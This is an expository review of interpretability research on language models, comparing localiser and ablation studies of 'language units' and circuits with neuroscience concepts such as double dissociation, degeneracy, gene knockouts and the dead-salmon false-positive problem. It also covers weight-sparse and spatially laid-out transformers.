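AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same contrast to language models. They used 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and recorded every coordinate of the residual stream after every layer. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates, which gives 131,072 "units". These are stream coordinates, not neurons in the MLP blocks. The researchers ranked them by Welch's t-statistic,

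t = (average on sentences − average on non-words) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240),

where s₁² and s₂² are the variances of the unit's activation in the two conditions. A unit that averages 3 on sentences and 2 on non-words, with a variance of 4 in both, has a t of about 5.5. They kept at most the top 1%, or about 1,310 units in Llama 3 8B.

The study covered 18 models, with 10 in each experiment. Before any ablation, the models continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". When the researchers ablated the top 1% of units, Mistral 7B mostly repeated the word "fool". Ablating the same number of random units left its continuation unchanged. On language benchmarks, ablating 0.125% of the units lowered scores by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units.

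The selected units also behaved somewhat like the brain's language network. They responded most to sentences, less to scrambled words or to nonsense with English grammar, and least to scrambled non-words. Small sets of them predicted people's brain activity better than random units did, but the difference was no longer significant when the sets included 1% of units, the share ablated in the "quick brown fox" test.

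The selected units form a "region" only in a loose sense. Unlike a patch of brain tissue, they are scattered over many layers, and their order within a layer is arbitrary. The same coordinate also counts as a new unit at each layer, even though the residual stream carries its value forward, so one selective coordinate could appear on the list many times.

### Outliers and circuits

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) doubt that these units form a language network. Some units in language models have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and storing those values less precisely can ruin a model. Hanna and colleagues argue that a contrast between activations tends to pick out such outliers, in which case setting them to zero would harm everything the model does.

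The scale of a unit's activations doesn't affect its rank, which weakens the first part of this objection. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 makes the top and bottom of the t formula both 20 times larger, so t stays the same. But an outlier that does distinguish sentences from non-words can still be selected, while a random 1% of units has only a 1% chance of including it. The comparison with random units therefore can't rule out that a few outliers caused most of the damage.

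AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that the damage isn't specific to language. Without these units, a model can't process the language in its prompt, so it fails any task given in words, whereas some patients who lose language can still do arithmetic.

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits instead, using a distinction from *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) between formal and functional competence. Formal competence means getting the form of language right, including grammar and word meanings, and in people it depends on the language network. Functional competence means using language to do things such as reasoning or recalling facts. They chose five tasks of each kind. The formal tasks included forming the plural of an invented word ("one trult", "two trults"), and the functional tasks included naming capitals and the indirect-object task.

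They ranked connections with EAP-IG in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, and took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%. If models had a single network for formal competence, the circuits for formal tasks should share many connections. The median overlap between two formal circuits was 15%, compared with 11% between a formal and a functional one. (Overlap here is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either.)

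Formal and functional tasks separated more clearly when Hanna and colleagues ran each circuit on the other tasks. Circuits did better on other tasks of the same kind than on tasks of the other kind. The separation is only partial, but it may be more informative than the overlap between circuits, since different sets of connections can carry out the same computation.

### Social and mathematical tasks

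AlKhamissi and colleagues also used localisers for two other brain networks. The multiple demand network responds more as a task gets harder, so its localiser contrasts hard sums with easy ones. The theory of mind network helps people reason about what others think. Its localiser contrasts ten stories about someone who holds a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, map or sign. Ablating the selected units had the expected effect on reasoning in only three of ten models and on social tasks in only four of ten.

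A larger test of the same two localisers had less favourable results. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) applied them to 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, with up to 90 billion parameters. They compared the effects of ablating the top 1% of units, random units and the least active 1%. Across six benchmarks, ablating the top units did not harm performance significantly more than ablating the controls. On a set of mathematics problems, ablating the least active units did significantly more harm than ablating the top units.

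Disabling the units from the arithmetic localiser also lowered scores on all three social benchmarks more than disabling the units from the social localiser did. Jamaa and colleagues suggest using broader sets of examples, because ten stories and some addition and subtraction cover little of either ability. They scored the answers that models wrote, whereas the earlier study compared the probabilities of the options, so some of the damage may have been to the models' ability to give a usable answer.

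### Units for grammar

Localisers may work better for narrower abilities. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) studied 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models, using 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for each phenomenon. Running the localiser separately on each half of the pairs gave two sets of units that overlapped by 63–95%, depending on the phenomenon.

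As a control, they randomly labelled half of the grammatical sentences "ungrammatical" and ran the localiser again. The overlap was then 1.03%, about what two random selections would share. This is good evidence that the localiser doesn't return the same outliers every time.

They then ablated the units and measured how often the model still preferred the grammatical sentence in pairs that the localiser had not used.

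| Units ablated | Replacement | Accuracy lost, selected units | Accuracy lost, random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | zero | 5.34% | 0.97% |
| 1% | zero | 7.61% | 1.68% |
| 5% | zero | 15.17% | 12.72% |
| 1% | average | 7.88% | 5.82% |

When 0.5% of units were ablated, the selected units did 5.5 times as much damage as random ones, but at 5% they did only 1.2 times as much. Ablating 5% of units is evidently harmful whichever units are chosen. The gap between selected and random units was also much smaller when activations were replaced with averages instead of zeros. Results varied widely between models. With the top 1% of units set to zero, a Gemma model lost 20.91% of its accuracy and a DeepSeek model lost 0.76%.

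No unit was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena, so there was no sign of a general grammar module. The main sign of shared units was in agreement. Units for one kind of agreement, such as between subject and verb, overlapped by 15–23% with those for other kinds, but by only 6–8% with those for unrelated phenomena. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that models treat agreement as a category. However, agreement units also overlapped by 13% with units that respond to an out-of-place noun or verb in a grammatical sentence, so some of the shared units may respond to anything odd in a sentence.

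### Double dissociation

Suppose damage to part A impairs task 1 but not task 2. Part A may be specialised for task 1, but task 1 may also just be harder, so that any damage would affect it first. Neuroscientists therefore look for a second part, B, whose loss impairs task 2 but not task 1. This pattern, called a double dissociation, is stronger evidence of specialisation than a single deficit, because a difference in difficulty can't make task 1 more fragile in one case and task 2 in the other.

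Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, looked for a double dissociation between Chinese and English in 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They ranked MLP neurons for each language by activation multiplied by the slope of the loss, zeroed the top-ranked ones, and measured the loss on new sentences in both languages. The selectivity of a set of neurons is the increase in loss on its own language minus the increase on the other.

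Ablating the Chinese neurons harmed performance in Chinese significantly more than in English in all 17 models. Ablating the English neurons harmed performance in English significantly more than in Chinese in only five models, so those five showed a full double dissociation.

The other 12 models may still have language-specific neurons. In Llama 3.1 70B, selectivity was +8.8 for the Chinese neurons and −4.2 for the English ones, although the English figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. We would get these scores if damaging each set harmed its own language by an extra 2.3, and any damage harmed Chinese by an extra 6.5. Adding the two scores cancels out the difference in how easily the two languages are harmed, and the sum was significantly positive in all 17 models.

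The result also depends on how researchers rank the neurons. When Wu and colleagues ranked them by how much more active they were in one language, they found significant selectivity for each language in seven of the nine models tested. They conclude only that most models have some language-specific structure that researchers can locate.

The same audit looked for neurons that respond to numbers. Some brain cells respond most to one number and less to numbers on either side of it. Ranking a model's neurons by their linear correlation with the number found only neurons whose activity steadily rises or falls as the number increases, because a neuron that peaks in the middle of the range has a low linear correlation. A ranking that allowed for curves found peaked neurons in every model. A linear readout of cities' latitude and longitude from the residual stream worked in all 17 models, but this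 test doesn't involve selecting units or ablating them.

### Four kinds of task

The strongest evidence for specialisation comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), which took its categories from neuroscience but did not use neuroscience's localiser. The study tested six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains. The researchers wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and used attribution patching to find the 0.1% of MLP neurons that mattered most for each task. They then ablated one task's neurons by replacing their activations with those from the alternative version of each problem, and tested the model on the other tasks.

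| Source of the ablated neurons | Accuracy lost in the same domain | Accuracy lost across domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The average loss was 25.9% within a domain and 2.5% across domains. Disabling each domain's neurons impaired its own tasks more than those of other domains, as a double dissociation requires. Results were similar whether the replacement values were zeros or averages.

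The language neurons here are very different from the units that AlKhamissi and colleagues found. Removing those units left models unable to write a sentence. Pairs that differ only in a detail such as singular or plural can reveal only the neurons that handle that detail, so the small loss on other tasks doesn't show that reasoning is independent of language in general.

Neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, although language also had many in early layers. Two tasks in the same domain shared only 12.9% of their neurons on average, and two in different domains shared 3.0%. Random sets of this size would share about 0.05%, so even tasks in different domains had far more neurons in common than expected by chance.

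Tasks in one domain often use similar words, which could make their neurons overlap. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which represents word meanings but performs no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. They found a division in GPT-2 between language and everything else, but not between the three kinds of reasoning. Controls for prompt similarity also supported the main result. The parallel with the brain is less certain, because many of the 46 tasks have not been tested on people in a scanner.

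### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, testing 131,072 units that don't respond to a contrast would give about 6,550 "significant" results.

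*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability methods, like brain imaging, can produce false findings. Its example uses BERT, an older language model, with random weights. When the network was given 300 sentences from film reviews, its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on them did better than guessing. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations. Other false findings survive this correction because they are large compared with chance, even though they are no larger than what the same method finds in a random network.

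The paper therefore recommends testing findings against null models. These can be networks with random weights, or a trained model with one block randomised, its activations rotated or the labels shuffled. Such tests can take little compute, because 20 random networks can be enough. If a trained network scores higher than all 20, the probability of that happening by chance is 1/21, or just under 5%.

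Localisers need such controls because a rule that keeps the top 1% of units always returns a set, even from a network that has learned nothing. A random network would probably have "language-selective" units too, since sentences and non-words consist of different tokens. If the units are stream coordinates, a random rotation would be a useful test. If ablating the top 1% of rotated coordinates did as much damage as ablating the top 1% of the original ones, the localiser would have found information in the stream but given no reason to assign it to particular coordinates.

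*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers the competing explanations that Méloux and colleagues found, even in tiny networks, a deeper problem. Null models can't solve it, and more data and better statistics would not decide between the explanations. The paper recommends using more varied interventions, which may rule out some explanations, and reporting all those that remain instead of picking one. Researchers who believe a network has one true mechanism need both steps as much as anyone, because they have to show that their evidence singles it out.

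## How do a network's units differ from cells, genes and organs?

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) notes that leaders in interpretability sometimes call their field the neuroscience of artificial neural networks. The two fields share many methods, but biologists have an advantage because a cell or an organ has properties that distinguish it from its surroundings regardless of its function. Biologists can use these properties to find the same part in another animal.

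### What sets a living part apart

A good example is the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of nerve cells that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. According to *When complex neuronal structures may not matter*, the ganglion of the crab *Cancer borealis* has 26 or 27 neurons of fourteen types. *Coupling between fast and slow oscillator circuits in Cancer borealis is temperature-compensated* explains that researchers identify each neuron by the nerve it follows to particular muscles. They can therefore find the same neuron in two crabs and then discover that it behaves differently in each.

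The table compares a nerve cell with three kinds of network part.

| Property | Nerve cell | Artificial neuron | Attention head | Learned feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | membrane | its own nonlinearity | its own attention pattern | none in the model itself |
| Type | set partly by its active genes | same formula as the rest of its layer | same formula as other heads | same formula as the rest of its dictionary |
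| Origin | a line of dividing cells | random starting weights | random starting weights | training of a second network |
| Neighbours | often related in function | arbitrary | arbitrary | arbitrary |
| Counterpart in another individual | often recognisable by type and place | must be matched by weights or behaviour | must be matched by weights or behaviour | must be matched by direction or behaviour |

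The architecture gives artificial neurons and attention heads definite boundaries before training starts, but every unit gets the same kind of boundary, so the boundaries don't distinguish a neuron that will detect Colorado from one that will detect plural subjects. Researchers can find induction heads in many models, but they recognise them by what they do, so they can't first identify "the induction head" by its place and then ask whether it performs induction.

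A nerve cell also has only one firing rate at any moment, whereas an artificial neuron can be active at many token positions at once. In this respect, an artificial neuron is more like a gene, which is the same in almost every cell of an animal but more active in some. Deleting a gene from the whole animal is like ablating a neuron at every token position, and deleting it from one tissue is like ablating the neuron at a single position.

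### Living parts with several jobs

A cell, gene or organ can have a clear boundary and still do several jobs. Many genes affect more than one trait, which biologists call pleiotropy. *Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017) describes mice whose skin cells lack the gene *Cd44*. Their skin is less stiff, their wounds heal more slowly, and their skin cells divide less in response to a particular chemical.

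Even the crab's well-identified neurons can change roles. One type, LPG, is normally active only in the fast pyloric rhythm, which repeats about once a second. In *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron*, researchers silenced another neuron and applied a signalling molecule from the crab's nervous system. LPG then took part in the slower chewing rhythm as well.

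In the prefrontal cortex, many neurons respond to combinations of things, such as what an animal has seen and what it must do next. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* traces the name for this, mixed selectivity, to work by Rigotti and colleagues. The response is usually nonlinear, which makes the mixture useful. Suppose a and b are two facts about a task, each 0 or 1, and a later cell can only add up its inputs with fixed weights. If one neuron has the value a and another b, the later cell can't detect when exactly one of the facts is true. A third neuron with the value a + b doesn't help, because the later cell could already compute that sum. But if the third neuron has the value ab, the later cell can compute

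a + b − 2ab,

which is 1 when exactly one of them is true and 0 otherwise. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains that such neurons raise the number of dimensions in the population's activity, and that the number of distinctions a later cell can make grows exponentially with it.

In this kind of mixing, later cells need the combination itself, whereas superposition comes from a shortage of dimensions. A neuron that responds to two things, in a brain or in a language model, could be a case of either, so researchers need to check how later parts use its output.

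Hu and colleagues describe how neuroscientists moved from explaining perception through single cells, such as those that respond to faces, to studying what many cells represent together and how their activity changes over time. One reason was that researchers could still decode task information from prefrontal cells after excluding the individually selective ones. But single cells remained relevant, because lesions and electrical stimulation showed that face-selective cells contribute to face perception.

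Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, give an example where single cells are more informative than common low-dimensional summaries of a population's activity. A place cell fires when a rat is in a particular spot, and a grid cell fires at many spots in a regular hexagonal pattern. The two kinds of cell evidently serve different purposes, yet the summaries of their populations look very similar. Whittington and Dorrell admit that other population analyses would separate the two, but the difference is obvious in recordings from individual cells.

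### The same rhythm from different settings

In biology, degeneracy is the ability of structurally different parts to perform the same function. The standard example is the genetic code, in which several three-letter DNA sequences can specify the same amino acid. In 2001, Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued that degeneracy occurs at every level of biology.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) measured how much of it a small circuit allows. They simulated the pyloric rhythm with three model neurons and seven synapses, the connections between neurons. Four synapses had five possible strengths and the other three had six. Two of the neurons came in five versions and the third in six. This gave

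5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 circuits.

About 20% of the circuits produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared the circuits with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 measures such as the length of each burst. About 2.2% of the circuits (452,516) were within the normal range on all 15. These circuits included every combination of neuron versions, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. The remaining synapse was weak in almost all of them, as it is in real animals. So a degenerate circuit can still contain a part whose setting matters a great deal.

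Living crabs also differ in the activity of their genes for ion channels, which control a neuron's electrical behaviour. *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits* (Otopalik, Lane and colleagues, 2017) reports that this activity often differs by a factor of two to six between animals. Two neurons of the same type in one crab had closely matching levels, so the differences between animals are not just measurement noise.

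This variation is in the settings of parts that researchers can identify in every animal. The rival circuits in language models differ because they are overlapping selections of parts from a single model with fixed weights. Two crabs are more like two separately trained models that do the same task with different weights. But in networks, the parts themselves can change while the procedure stays the same. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes, although different components carried it out. They also cite evidence that separately trained sparse autoencoders can find different features that occupy the same subspaces.

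Degeneracy differs from redundancy, where the parts are interchangeable. Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, argue that researchers must test solutions under conditions that played no part in selecting them to tell the two apart, because counting solutions isn't enough. Redundant parts will succeed and fail together, while degenerate ones will eventually differ. Paclet and Duprat cite two circuits for the crab's chewing rhythm that behave alike in normal conditions and under one disturbance, but diverge under another. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* notes that pyloric circuits with the same normal rhythm also break down in different ways at extreme temperatures.

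The same test could help compare rival circuits in a language model. Circuits that differ only in which interchangeable connections the search kept should give the same right and wrong answers on new kinds of prompt. If their answers diverge, the circuits differ in more than interchangeable connections.

Degeneracy can also make averages misleading. Bernard (2023), in *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, imagines an imprecise machine that computes the square root of 4 and returns values near 2 half the time and near −2 the other half. The average is close to zero, which is not a square root of 4. Similarly, blocking one ion channel might disrupt the rhythm in some animals and do nothing in others, so the average effect would describe neither group. The average effect of a network component over many prompts or trained models can mislead in the same way.

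### Knockouts and ablations

A knockout is a mutation meant to eliminate a gene's function, and a knockdown reduces the amount of the gene's working product. Both resemble ablation, but organisms often adapt to a missing gene. El-Brolosy and Stainier report that only about 20% of yeast's protein-coding genes are essential for growth in the laboratory. A gene that seems unnecessary may have a substitute or matter only in conditions the laboratory doesn't provide.

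In zebrafish, knocking down the gene *egfl7* causes severe blood vessel defects, but most fish with a mutated *egfl7* have no obvious defects. Toxicity from the knockdown chemical seems an unlikely explanation, because the chemical caused few or no defects when researchers injected it into the mutants, which had little or no working gene left to suppress. The mutants produced more of certain related proteins, while the knockdown fish did not. Some of this compensation seems to be a response to the mutation itself, not to the missing protein.

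The effect of deleting a gene also depends on when and in which cells it is deleted. Mice that lack the gene *Sirt1* throughout the body have no obvious liver defects, but mice that lack it only in liver cells develop fatty livers. El-Brolosy and Stainier suggest that a compensating network may form during early development, although interactions between tissues could also explain some of these differences.

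A language model can also compensate when researchers ablate a head, but only the activations of its other parts change, not their weights. The closest equivalent of a lifelong knockout would be training a model without the head from the start, or continuing to train it after removing the head, so that the other weights could adapt. An ordinary ablation is closer to a sudden silencing. It can therefore show that the present model relies on a head, but not that a model needs such a head to learn the task.

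A substitute can become more active without repairing the damage. *Exon-dependent transcriptional adaptation by exon-junction complex proteins Y14/RNP-4 and MAGOH/MAG-1* reports that in the roundworm *C. elegans*, some mutations in genes needed for the response to nose touch increase the activity of a related gene, yet the worms still don't respond normally. Likewise, to show that a backup head has taken over, researchers have to measure how much of the model's behaviour it restores, not only how its activity changes.

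Removing parts together can reveal how they depend on each other. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on a region of the mouse brain that prepares movements and has a copy in each hemisphere. After researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the normal pattern, but when they silenced both sides, the pattern had not returned by the end of the waiting period before the movement. Either side could maintain the plan and help the other recover, so silencing one side alone would have made each look less important than it was.

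### Lesions in a microprocessor

Biologists have no complete explanation against which to check the results of a lesion. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried neuroscience's methods on a system that engineers fully understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from the Apple I and early game consoles, running *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

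The researchers "lesioned" one of the chip's roughly 3,500 transistors at a time by forcing its input high so that it stayed on. They then checked whether each game could still start up and draw its first frame.

| Effect of the lesion | Transistors |
|---|---|
| No game failed | 1,565 |
| One game failed | 186 |
| Two games failed | 200 |
| All three games failed | 1,560 |

No part of the chip is specialised for any game. Its transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. Removing a transistor stops only *Donkey Kong* if the other two games happen not to need the damaged operation before their first frame. By the usual reasoning, that transistor would be a "Donkey Kong transistor", but testing other games, or a later stage of the same games, could give a different list of game-specific transistors.

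Recording was also misleading. Some transistors switched on at a rate that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, although the researchers knew these transistors had no direct role in setting it. Methods that summarise the activity of all the transistors recovered real signals, including the chip's clock, but didn't show how the chip reads an instruction, carries it out and stores the result.

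A transistor is a discrete part with a fixed place and a known operation, but engineers explain a chip through registers and adders, each made of many transistors. Likewise, the units that explain a language model could each consist of many neurons, even if every neuron had a clear meaning.

Interpretability researchers can inspect every weight and activation, repeat a run under the same conditions, and change any number. Biologists lack this access, since a brain recording usually covers only a small fraction of the cells and an animal is never in exactly the same state twice. But complete access doesn't guarantee an explanation. Jonas and Kording had it too, in a deterministic simulation that gave the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

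Jonas and Kording lacked control over the program their chip ran, and they say that lesions would have been more informative if it had repeated a single operation, such as one sum. Interpretability researchers can get closer to this with prompts that differ in one word. They can also use activation patching to test what information a part carries. Forcing a transistor on, as the chip study did, is more like ablation with a fixed value, which mainly tests whether the system can still work. The study is therefore a stronger warning about ablation alone than about ablation combined with controlled prompts and patching. Jonas and Kording could also check their conclusions against the chip's known design, but researchers have no such design for a trained language model.

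### Why living parts specialise

Whittington and Dorrell think that a few physical limits explain much of why neurons have distinct roles. Firing uses energy, and a neuron can't fire at a negative rate. Suppose two neurons must represent two independent quantities, a and b, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. If each neuron represents one quantity, their firing rates add up to 1 on average. Now suppose they represent mixtures instead:

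neuron 1 = (a + b)/√2 and neuron 2 = (a − b)/√2 + 1/√2.

The added 1/√2 keeps neuron 2's rate from going negative when b exceeds a, but it raises the average sum of the two rates to 1.41, which is 41% more activity for the same information. Saving energy therefore favours one quantity per neuron, provided the two quantities occur in sufficiently varied combinations. If a and b are closely related, a mixture may use less energy.

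Long connections between neurons in the brain take up space and use energy, so it helps for neurons that work together to be close to each other. Genes also influence which type a cell becomes during development. For example, a typical biological neuron either excites or inhibits the cells it connects to, while an artificial neuron can excite some and inhibit others.

Evolution may favour separate parts. In his 1962 paper on complexity, Herbert Simon imagined two watchmakers who are often interrupted. One builds stable subassemblies, and the other has to start again whenever he puts down an unfinished watch. The first finishes far more watches, and Simon argued that complex systems likewise evolve faster when there are stable intermediate forms. Separation may also let a mutation improve one part without damaging the rest.

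Few of these pressures apply to language models. Neurons in gated MLPs can have negative activations, and training doesn't usually penalise activity or the distance between two neurons. It often penalises large weights, but the usual penalty is the sum of their squares, which a rotation doesn't change. Training also adjusts all the weights together at every step, so it depends less on parts that can change independently.

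### Networks with fewer connections

Researchers can add such pressures to see whether more discrete parts appear. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also allowed only about one in four activations to be nonzero.

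This restriction gives the residual stream's coordinates a meaning that they mostly lack in ordinary models. Rotating the stream would turn many of the zero weights into nonzero ones, so the axes aren't arbitrary. Each neuron can also read from only a few coordinates and write to only a few.

Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple choices between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they mean-ablated everything else. At the same level of performance, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with a similar loss on its training task. Removing the circuit from the sparse model badly damaged performance, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

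One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections, and works in two steps.

1. In the first MLP block, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

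These components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The circuit is far more separate than a typical circuit in an ordinary model, but unlike a cell, it has no membrane.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and then applies a threshold. If the signal is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere, two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05. If this explanation is right, the model should fail on long nested lists, and it does. Ordinary models of similar ability fail in the same way. This is good evidence for the explanation, since the researchers had not used long lists to find the circuit. But the circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that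 anyone could easily trace it without examples of the task.

The researchers chose the three circuits they studied by hand partly because those circuits looked simple. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports the wider claim. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

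To achieve this separation, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. At a fixed total size, removing more weights makes circuits simpler but the model less capable. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models to match the most capable ordinary ones.

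They therefore also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change through a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second example. These preliminary results suggest that some units in a sparse model correspond to something in an ordinary one, even if the ordinary model doesn't keep it in a separate part.

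### Networks with a spatial layout

Other researchers have given a network's units positions, somewhat like those of cells in tissue. *TopoLM* (2024) placed the units of each attention and MLP layer on a square grid and added a spatial loss that encourages nearby units to respond alike. The model's loss on ordinary text was 3.075, compared with 2.966 for the same design without the spatial loss, so the probability it gave to the correct next token was typically about 10% lower.

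*Topoformer* (2025) restricted connections to nearby units instead. Maps of related responses developed in every layer of a larger model, and the paper reports no significant loss in performance. Whittington and Dorrell describe similar results in vision, where penalties on wiring length produced layouts like those in the brain's visual areas.

In these networks, a unit's neighbours provide information about what it does, but a smooth map needn't have boundaries, and a cluster of similar units needn't have a single function. Position also plays a different role in the two methods. Swapping two neurons in TopoLM's MLP blocks, along with all their weights, could raise the spatial loss but wouldn't change the predictions. In Topoformer, position limits which units can connect, so it is part of how the network computes, as it is in a brain.
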